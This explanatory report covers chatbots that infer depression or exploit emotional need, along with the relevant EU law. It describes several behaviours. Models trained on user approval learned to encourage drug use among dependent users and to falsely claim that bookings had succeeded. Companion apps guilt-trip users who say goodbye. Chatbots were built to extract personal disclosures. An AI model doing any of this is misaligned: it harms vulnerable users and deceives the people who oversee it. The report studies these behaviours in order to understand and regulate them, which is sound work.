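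The experiment didn't test what a psychological profile adds, but the covert chatbot had the most useful fact for its purpose, which side each person was on, and still had very little effect. This is evidence against the idea that an operator can easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would still be a million people, but an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

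The result is less reassuring about emotional influence. Most people probably don't often mention economic policy to a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. Someone who talks to a chatbot about loneliness every night would give it a chance to influence them in every conversation. They might also want advice, whereas the people in the experiment hadn't asked for anyone's opinion on the policy.

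### Why results for depression could differ

None of the experiments above tailored messages to depression, anxiety or loneliness. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder. The small effects of personality and demographic data are therefore only indirect evidence about what an operator could do after inferring that someone is depressed.

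Facts seem to account for most of the effect when AI changes political opinions or beliefs in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, but was not instructed to persuade, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 11.6 points. Without facts, the reduction was 3.8 points. A message that plays on loneliness may not need facts, so the finding that facts matter more than profiles might not apply to it.

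*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Influence that exploits a weakness can also be manipulative, even without deception. Most of the political experiments tested whether AI could win an argument, which an operator doesn't need to do to keep a lonely user paying for a companion app.

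These experiments also used profiles mainly to choose the wording of a message, whereas an advertiser can use one to choose the person or the moment. Someone who has been waking at four all week doesn't need to be persuaded to want sleeping tablets, so an advert only has to appear at the right time. The failure of personality-matched wording is weak evidence about whether this kind of targeting would work.

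Averages could also hide a strong effect on a few people. The gain of 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' large political experiments could mean that everyone became slightly easier to persuade, or that a tenth of the participants moved by an extra 4.3 points and the rest not at all. The average doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and an operator might care mainly about the people who respond most.

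But people with depression could also be harder to influence than others. Someone too worn out to face a family party may not have the energy to respond to an offer. Wrong inferences would reduce the effect further. With a model as imprecise as Sehgal and colleagues', a message written for people with depression wouldn't fit most of the people who received it.

Researchers can't ethically settle the question by trying to exploit people who are unwell. Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions and deliberately avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. A safer experiment would test whether a profile can help people. Researchers could recruit people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and randomly give each person one of three messages about seeking help: a general one, one fitted to their own symptoms, or one fitted to somebody else's. They could then count how many in each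 group booked an appointment. If the message fitted to people's own symptoms worked much better than the other two, it would be reasonable to worry that the same information could help sell them something they didn't need.

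## Systems that draw out disclosures or exploit emotional need

A chatbot doesn't need a stored profile to influence someone, because it can ask a question, read the answer and adjust what it says next. Many people would answer if it replied to the invented request about the sister with "That sounds exhausting. How long have you been sleeping badly?" The same question could come from a chatbot meant to help, one collecting information, or one trained to keep people talking.

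### Estimating depression without asking about it

In 2025, eRisk, a research workshop that runs competitions on detecting mental health risks from text, added a task on drawing out signs of depression through conversation. Each team built a system that talked to language models playing characters with a set level of depression. The system had to estimate each character's score on the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a questionnaire that rates 21 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 63, and name up to four main symptoms. The organisers banned direct questions about depression and designed the characters to dodge them, but allowed questions about sleep, energy or plans for the week.

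The winning team, Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, used one language model to hold the conversation and another to score the symptoms after each reply and pick the next topic. The conversations were short, at about 6.5 messages on average. The team tried three styles:

| Style | Right severity category | Average error in points | Main symptoms identified |
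| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions only | 41% | about 8 | 21% |
| Questions with empathy | 66% | about 5 | 21% |
| Questions with empathy and an invented personal story | 58% | about 4 | 29% |

Empathy seems to have helped, but there were only 12 characters, so 66% against 41% means eight right answers instead of five. The small errors are also less impressive than they look. The characters' true scores ranged from 5 to 40, and scoring everyone 18 without any conversation would have been off by about 11 points on average, which is better than the results listed for three of the five teams.

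The 2026 competition had 20 characters, and 21 teams finished. The two leading teams each put 55% of the characters in the right severity category. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes the second-placed entry. One character had a true score of 6, which is minimal, but two versions of the team's system gave it 28 and 20, which are both moderate. Another character denied being hard on itself in one session and said in another that it definitely was. The team's best version dealt with such inconsistency by interviewing every character 20 times and comparing the results. This wouldn't work on a real person, who would remember the earlier interviews.

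Tests on simulated people can't show how well any of this works on real people. To create the 2025 characters, Wang, Perez and colleagues (*TalkDep*, 2025) gave a language model a written profile with a depression score, up to four symptoms to display, a life history and a style of speech based on research into how depressed people talk. Two psychologists who had not worked on the design rated the characters 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms.

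The more serious problem is circularity. Wang and colleagues also gave each character sample conversations, and they kept a set of samples only if another language model could use it to estimate the intended score to within five points. The characters had therefore already been screened for whether a language model could read them. Real people may omit symptoms, give false answers or leave when the questions become personal.

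### Chatbots designed to obtain personal information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at King's College London that randomly assigned 502 adults to chat with one of 12 chatbots. Some were ordinary, but the researchers had instructed the others to collect personal information, either by asking outright, by giving useful help first, or by being empathetic. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

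All three kinds of chatbot designed to collect personal information obtained more of it than the ordinary chatbots did. More than 90% of the people who used the data-collecting chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form offering a more personalised chat in return. This comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because they can keep asking after someone declines, while a form only has to be skipped once.

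The empathetic chatbots collected less information than those that asked outright or helped first, but what they collected was more likely to be true. Of the 40 participants the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had used one of those two kinds, four an empathetic chatbot and three an ordinary one. People trusted the empathetic chatbots as much as the ordinary ones, and nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with them, whereas someone who had used a blunter version felt "interrogated". People who notice that a question is intrusive can make up a name, but the empathetic chatbots gave them much less warning.

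People mostly revealed mundane details, such as their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health and income less often, and the study didn't measure anyone's mental health. The participants were experienced paid volunteers, who may answer questions more readily than most people.

### How training on approval can reward exploitation

Zhan and colleagues told their chatbots to collect information. A developer could also end up with an exploitative chatbot without asking for one, by training it on users' approval. In simplified form, the training works like this:

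1. The model replies to a large number of users.
2. Users give some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that replies like the approved ones become more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The developer puts the adjusted model in front of users and repeats the process.

A model trained to earn approval might have 1,000 users who are tempted to start drinking again. Of these, 980 approve only of honest advice and 20 approve only of encouragement to drink. If the model has to treat everyone alike, honest advice earns the most approvals, 980. But if the 20 write in a recognisable way, the model can get all 1,000 approvals by encouraging only them to drink. It can learn to do this without anyone labelling them as vulnerable, just from which replies earn approval after which kinds of message.

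Targeting increases total approvals only if the clue is quite precise. If 18 of the 20 show the clue in their messages, encouraging everyone who shows it gains 18 approvals but loses one for each of the other 980 users who shows it too. The total therefore rises only if fewer than 18 of those 980 show it. Clues as unreliable as the word counts that Sehgal and colleagues used to predict depression would lose far more approvals than they gained. Someone who says outright what they want to hear gives the model a much better clue.

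Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this can happen with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Users whose backgrounds made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot approved when it encouraged them to go ahead, while those who seemed independent approved of good advice.

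Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted these users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible, so it could learn to use other differences between the groups.

This version was hard to detect because it scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but it could backfire. In a different setting, where a booking tool kept failing, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to claim that it had made the booking, while the one trained on filtered data learned to talk users out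 of the trip.

These models were small by today's standards, although Williams and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters. The bigger limitation is that they decided in advance which users would approve of what. Their experiment shows that training can produce targeting when such users exist and are recognisable, but not how often either condition holds in a real product.

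### Approval and engagement in real products

Companies do train chatbots on signals like these. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on the "love" reactions that users gave to its replies. A program was used to predict these reactions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate across ten earlier updates. The paper recommends combining this signal with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because a model trained on love reactions alone would overemphasize sounding positive.

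Meta has optimised its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports week-long randomised tests of eight new models between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

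Unlike the method Williams and colleagues tested, Meta's took its main training signal from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting, but ended up using these predictions only to select training examples. The results are averages, so they can't show whether people stayed because the conversation had improved or because some lonely users found it harder to stop.

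The best evidence on real users' approval comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because Claude emphatically agreed with a claim such as that the user was the target of a conspiracy. This kind of potential was more common in conversations with signs of vulnerability.

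The team also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Real users therefore sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them, as Williams and colleagues had assumed. Some users later had regrets, including a number who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them.

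None of this shows that training taught Claude to target vulnerable people. They may ask more often for reassurance or for someone to decide for them, and a model that agrees too readily with everyone would then do them the most harm. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT was not reliably more sycophantic towards users with more depressive symptoms, which counts against targeting, at least for depression.

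### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner, and many make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in some of the logs they did so in more than half of very long conversations.

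The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract describes the exchanges as 1,200 "real farewells".

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
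| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Some replies hinted at something the user would miss, and others implied that the companion would suffer or role-played holding the user back. The most common type, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. If all replies of this type count as ordinary warmth, the average drops to about 25%.

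To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then send a ready-made goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
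| Wanting to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Saying the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, comes from the messages in the first two rows. People sent almost no further messages after the plain goodbye, so even a few more count as a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds. Much of the extra engagement was reluctant. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many stayed polite, even when the companion had pretended to grab them.

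Curiosity helped explain why the promise of one more thing worked so well, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the replies. A further experiment found that this tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It therefore doesn't depend on a long relationship with the user or a psychological profile, because the user's goodbye is enough to trigger it. The experiments didn't compare lonely or depressed people with others, so they don't show whether emotional need makes people easier to keep in a conversation.

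De Freitas and colleagues also showed the exchanges to 1,137 other people and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the companion that existed only for the user, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing, which kept people longest, averaged 43 and so caused no more backlash than the neutral reply. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative behaviour would probably miss this tactic.

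### Intent, side effects and ordinary warmth

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the apps reply this way. Developers may have told the companions to delay people who want to leave, or training for engagement may have produced this behavior without anyone asking for it. The characters' authors may also be responsible. The researchers talked to popular characters on three of the apps, and users of Character.ai create their own. A companion that grabs people's arms may be playing a character written as a possessive boyfriend. Flourish's result shows that a companion can let people leave, but it doesn't show which of these causes Flourish avoided.

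Each explanation would leave different evidence. Written instructions to keep users from leaving, or a company test that ranked farewell replies by time spent in the app, would show that the operator intended the habit. If the habit appeared only after training for engagement and no instruction mentioned it, it would be a side effect. Ordinary warmth should be just as common in a model not trained for engagement, and it should stop when the user says goodbye again. A side effect can also become intentional if the operator notices it and keeps it because engagement figures look good. Meta's paper documents an intention to increase engagement, but not an intention to exploit anyone.

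People disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. One view is that it does, because manipulating is something an agent sets out to do. Rain can keep a lonely person indoors with a chatbot all evening, but the rain isn't manipulating them. If intent didn't matter, a sincere "I'll miss you" might also count as manipulation, and the word would no longer be a serious accusation.

On this view, the model that Williams and colleagues trained was manipulative only if it had something like an intention of its own. The reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes looked like one, and often included a plan to mislead a susceptible user, usually with the stated aim of helping that user. But Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it can't establish whether the model had an intention.

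The other view is that manipulation depends on how the influence works. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, define one kind as patterns in a chatbot's output that steer people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments on policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they change what people believe or do. Neither approach requires knowing what the model or its developer intended, and someone who stays in a conversation out of guilt loses the same amount of time whether or not the developer planned it.

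For trained systems, this second view is more convincing. Rain doesn't fall because it keeps lonely people indoors, whereas training strengthens a behaviour *because* it worked on somebody. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment would not have learned to encourage drug use if dependent users hadn't approved of it, so its behaviour exists only because of their weakness. Intent still matters for blame, since a company that scripts guilt trips has done something worse than one that failed to notice them. (Legal bans on exploiting vulnerability have their own tests.)

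An operator can test for the problem without deciding what to call it. It could send its model the same request from a user who sounds dependent and from one who sounds independent, then compare the advice. It could also count how often the model lets users leave the first time they say goodbye.

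## European law on inferred health data and manipulation

An operator that infers from an EU user's chats that the user is depressed, and records this, is almost certainly processing health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits this unless an exception applies. For a general-purpose chatbot, the only realistic exception is usually the user's explicit consent. It is much less clear whether the prohibition also covers the chats before anyone has drawn a conclusion from them. The AI Act, a separate EU law, restricts some ways of influencing people but doesn't generally ban inferring depression from text.

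### What the GDPR counts as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that reveal information about their health status. The information can come from sources other than a doctor or the person concerned. Recital 35, part of the law's explanatory introduction, includes future health and "disease risk", so a score that gives only a probability of depression can be health data.

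Article 9(1) prohibits processing health data and other special category data, such as data revealing political opinions or religious beliefs. Processing includes collecting, storing, reading and combining data. Article 9(2) lists the exceptions, and these are the ones a chatbot operator might try to use:

| Exception | Would it cover inferring depression from chats? |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit consent for specified purposes | Yes, if the user agreed to this particular use |
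| Protecting someone's life when they are unable to consent | Only in rare emergencies |
| Data the person has "manifestly made public" | Not for private chats |
| Substantial public interest, under an EU or national law | Only if such a law exists |
| Healthcare | Possibly for a clinic's chatbot, but not for a general-purpose one |

Companies often justify using ordinary personal data by citing a contract with the user or their own "legitimate interests", but neither is on the Article 9 list. Someone who types "I take antidepressants" has disclosed this but hasn't agreed to let the operator build a profile of their mental health. Agreeing to a long privacy policy probably isn't enough either.

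### From a partner's name to a medicine order

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has issued three judgments on issues closely related to inferring depression from chat logs, but it has never ruled on that practice itself.

The earliest ruling is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of the declarants' partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing special category data because the name, though not sensitive in itself, can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

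The Court read Article 9 of the GDPR as covering indirect information about health. The article refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health, which could suggest that health data need a more direct link to the topic. The Court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal". The rule therefore also applies to an operator that deduces a user's depression instead of being told about it. But the case involved a partner's name, which is usually a strong clue to sexual orientation, and the Court didn't decide how weak a clue could be.

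In *Meta Platforms* (2023), case C-252/21, the CJEU considered how Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data allow sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. An operator therefore couldn't defend a "depressed" label by showing that the user was well, or by saying that it only wanted to sell advertising. The Court left the German court to decide whether Facebook's data allowed such information to be revealed, so some link to a sensitive subject is still necessary.

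The Meta judgment matters for chat histories in two other ways. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The Court also limited the exception for public data to cases where users clearly chose, with full knowledge of the settings, to let an unlimited number of people see the data. Many people whose shared ChatGPT links appeared in search engines probably made no such choice, so a company that copied their conversations couldn't safely rely on this exception.

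*ND v DR* (2024), case C-21/23, usually called Lindenapotheke, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued because customers hadn't been able to consent to the use of their health data. The CJEU held that the order details were health data because someone could deduce information about health from them. This applied even though the medicines didn't need a prescription and were only probably meant for the customers who ordered them.

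The judgment still allows the pharmacist to process such orders, either under the healthcare exception or with explicit consent that customers give after an accurate, complete and easily understandable explanation of the processing. A chatbot operator that wanted to infer depression would have to explain the inference just as clearly before asking for consent.

### How likely an inference has to be

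In Lindenapotheke, the Court accepted "a certain degree of probability", but the doubt there was mainly about who would take the medicine, whereas with chat logs it is about whether there is any illness at all. A flag from the word-count model that Sehgal and colleagues tested on ChatGPT histories raised the chance of at least moderate symptoms only modestly. The Court has never said whether that is enough for an inference to count as health data. There must be some minimum probability, because otherwise a person's name would count as health data just because some share of all people are depressed.

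Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, reads the judgment as adding a general "probability test" to the earlier requirement that data be capable of revealing something sensitive. This reading is plausible, but the Court gave no threshold and wasn't dealing with a statistical model.

The threshold matters much less for the operator's conclusion than for the chats. An entry such as "probably depressed" is a statement about someone's health, and under the Meta judgment, it doesn't matter whether the entry is accurate. An operator that stored the word-count model's flags would hold health data about everyone flagged, including those flagged by mistake. Arguably, the same would be true for everyone else, since "probably not depressed" also describes a person's health.

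Whether a chat is itself health data depends on what it contains. A message about taking antidepressants is health data, and a request for a pasta recipe normally isn't. The invented message to the sister is harder to classify, because waking at four every day for a week could count as information about health even if nobody infers depression from it. It is also uncertain whether personality scores are health data. A high neuroticism score is associated with a higher risk of depression, but none of the three judgments makes it health data.

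### The dispute over a broad reading

The main argument for reading Article 9 broadly is that a narrow reading would be easy to get around. An operator could call a group of users "evening comfort seekers" instead of "depressed" and treat them the same way. The Court has repeatedly justified its broad reading by citing the GDPR's aim of giving people a high level of protection.

A problem with a broad reading is that it could cover almost everyone's chat history. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.3% of the ChatGPT conversations they studied. If each conversation independently had a 21.3% chance of including such information, 91% of users would have shared some after ten conversations. The real share would be lower because some people discuss their health much more than others, but most regular users would probably share some eventually. If their histories can't be separated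 into sensitive and ordinary parts, the operator would need an Article 9 exception just to store them.

Operators would probably respond by asking everyone for explicit consent at sign-up. Most people would click "agree", and a protection meant for unusually sensitive data would become a formality. Regulators could instead overlook most breaches, but then nobody would know which breaches they would punish.

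In Lindenapotheke, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser whose opinions don't bind the Court, proposed a narrower test for which data deserve the stricter protection (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 25 April 2024*). According to Fiorentini, the test would have depended on the context, who held the data and how certain the conclusions drawn from it were. Szpunar thought the medicine orders allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions, and he warned that stricter rules would make online shopping more complicated and expensive. Fiorentini finds his test persuasive and objects that, under the Court's approach, buying a book about a politician could count as sensitive data about the buyer's opinions.

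Szpunar's test would work badly for chatbots. Fiorentini suggests that it might exempt a company without the expertise to interpret the data, but any operator can now ask a language model to look for signs of depression. Because the test also emphasises certainty, a company whose flags were mostly wrong might escape a rule that a company with an accurate model would have to follow, even though wrong labels can hurt people too.

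A more workable test would look at what the operator does with the text. Fiorentini cites 2015 guidance from European data protection regulators that took roughly this approach. Its definition of health data excluded data from which nobody could reasonably draw conclusions about health, such as a step count, but the same data could become health data once someone used them to determine a person's health. Under this test, recipe requests in chat logs would not be health data until an operator searched them for signs of depression. The test does not fit easily with the Court's view that a company's aim is irrelevant, and to enforce it regulators would need to find out what operators do internally.

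Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, would go further and abandon special categories. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that inference makes the line between sensitive and ordinary data unworkable, and that the law should focus on harm and risk instead. His criticism fits chat logs well, but a rule based on harm would make users wait for evidence of harm, which is hard to get, whereas Article 9 applies before anyone has been hurt.

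### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that European law protects people much better against the collection of data than against the conclusions companies draw from it. They propose a new right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

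1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The word-count model would fail the third test for almost any decision about an individual. The model for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, might pass if it were used to offer support to Ash's own users. An operator that used the Ash model to choose adverts would still have to justify that purpose, and better accuracy wouldn't help.

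When Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, it was unclear whether Article 9 covered a sensitive inference only if the company intended to make it and it was reliable. The court has since rejected both conditions in the Meta judgment. This closes part of the gap they identified, but it only settles when the prohibition applies. If a user gives explicit consent, the operator doesn't have to pass anything as specific as the three tests, although the GDPR's general principles of fairness and accuracy still apply.

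The proposal has practical problems. Companies may refuse to explain their methods by calling them trade secrets, and somebody has to decide which purposes are acceptable. Challenging a depression label is also harder than correcting a wrong address, because the person may have to provide more health information to disprove it. The proposal isn't law, but its three tests are useful for judging an operator's case for making an inference at all.

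### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. An earlier leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal sensitive information directly. This change would have undone much of what the Court had decided about inferences, and the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

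The proposal instead adds an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special category data that end up in AI training sets, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. Supporters, for example in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), say it covers data that appear there incidentally. Under the Commission's text, developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from being used in the system's output.

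This would help a company whose training data happened to include someone's remark about antidepressants, but not one that set out to profile depressed users, because it would be seeking the data it was supposed to avoid. But the text covers operating an AI system as well as developing one, so some operators might still try to rely on it.

The Omnibus is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the position kept the existing definition of personal data and included safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own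 position in February. Final negotiations can begin only after that. As of December 2026, Article 9 and the three judgments therefore apply unchanged.

Separate amendments to the AI Act have already passed. They allow companies to use special category data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A developer might need this to check whether a depression model works worse for Black users, because the test requires data on both ethnicity and health, but the amendments don't permit the developer to use the same data for adverts.

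### Manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to what AI systems do as well as to the data they use. Three of the bans in its Article 5 are relevant here:

| Provision | What it bans | Harm required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and change what they decide | Significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely |
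| Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation to materially distort someone's behaviour | Significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | None |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The 2026 amendments kept the law's main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

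The two bans on distorting behaviour cover systems that have this effect as well as those built to have it. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged drug use among dependent users, could therefore fall under Article 5(1)(a) if a company released it, even without proof that the company intended this effect.

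The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what companion apps do. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds, which is not significant harm by itself. Harm can build up over time, though, so a regulator might have a case if an app used such replies every night on someone who was losing sleep or spending money they couldn't afford. The regulator would still have to show that the replies caused the harm or were likely to.

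Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerability, looks better suited to depression, though it doesn't mention the condition. A long-term mental impairment can count as a disability, so someone with severe chronic depression may be covered, while someone who scores 11 on the PHQ-9 during a bad fortnight may not be. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. But it excludes loneliness from the "specific social or economic situation" that the article requires, because anyone can be lonely, so users of companion apps aren't covered just because they are lonely. The Commission suggests that Article 5(1)(a) might apply instead, but that would also require proof that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

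### Emotion recognition in voices, faces and text

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use this term or mention biometric data, so it could be read as covering typed text. In its guidelines, the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. Under this reading, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from what someone wrote, but it does cover inferring them from how they typed, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic.

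In the tests of Kintsugi's recordings, a model that received only transcripts did almost as well as one that received only audio. On the Commission's reading, however, this ban would prevent an employer from using the audio model on its staff but not the text model. An employer using the text model would still have to comply with the GDPR, under which employees can rarely give valid consent because they may be afraid to refuse.

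At least for biometric data, the Commission would reject a company's argument that neither model falls under the ban because depression isn't an emotion. It says in its guidelines that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited and wouldn't qualify for the medical exception.

The ban also doesn't cover chatbots that people use at home. Their operators may infer emotions from a voice or face if they comply with the GDPR, but the AI Act requires them to tell the people affected. The Act also classes systems that do this as high-risk, although the 2026 amendments postponed most of the resulting duties until December 2027. Neither rule covers systems that infer emotions from typed messages.

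### Enforcement so far

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot concerns Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind it, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a lawful basis for its processing, had given users inadequate privacy information and had no age checks in place when the authority first intervened. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

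The decision shows that regulators can act against a foreign chatbot company without proving emotional manipulation. But the fine wasn't for inferring anyone's mental health. No European authority appears to have penalised a chatbot operator for that, so nobody has tested how the three judgments apply to a depression score.

In Lindenapotheke, the CJEU also held that countries may let competitors, not just regulators, take action over GDPR breaches by suing under unfair competition law. A German chatbot company could therefore try to stop a rival from profiling depressed users. Not every country allows this. According to Fiorentini, a Dutch court refused to allow such a claim in 2021.

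Users can sue for compensation, but someone with a secret depression score would first have to find out that it existed. They would also have to show that they suffered harm. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal company, which had used statistics to guess people's political leanings, a man claimed €1,000 because he was offended by the party the company had linked him with. The Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough by itself, though the harm doesn't have to be serious.

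### Three cases

If a chatbot's software concludes that a user may be suicidal and alerts a friend, it is processing health data, whether the user said so outright or the software inferred it. Explicit consent can cover this if the user chose the friend in advance and clearly agreed to both the monitoring and the alerts. Without consent, the operator has a weaker legal case, even though the alert could save a life. The exception for protecting life applies only when the person is unable to consent, and being in distress doesn't necessarily meet that condition. In the Meta judgment, the Court also rejected protecting life as a general, preventive reason for a commercial social network to process everyone's data.

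Lawmakers could fix this with a specific law under the public interest exception. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has such a law to protect children and adults at risk. The law could also require operators to delete flags after a fixed time. The AI Act is unlikely to prohibit alerts, because honest ones aren't manipulative.

Suppose an operator groups users who show signs of depression and lets a company advertise sleeping aids to them. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits this without explicit consent, even if many of them are not depressed. Giving the group a harmless name doesn't change this if membership still reveals something about health.

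The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. The ban clearly covers Facebook and Instagram, but it may not cover adverts inside a private chatbot, because the law defines a platform as a service that makes its users' information available to the public. The AI Act would add little in most cases, since an advert for sleeping aids rarely causes significant harm, though an advert that pushed gambling on someone during a manic episode might.

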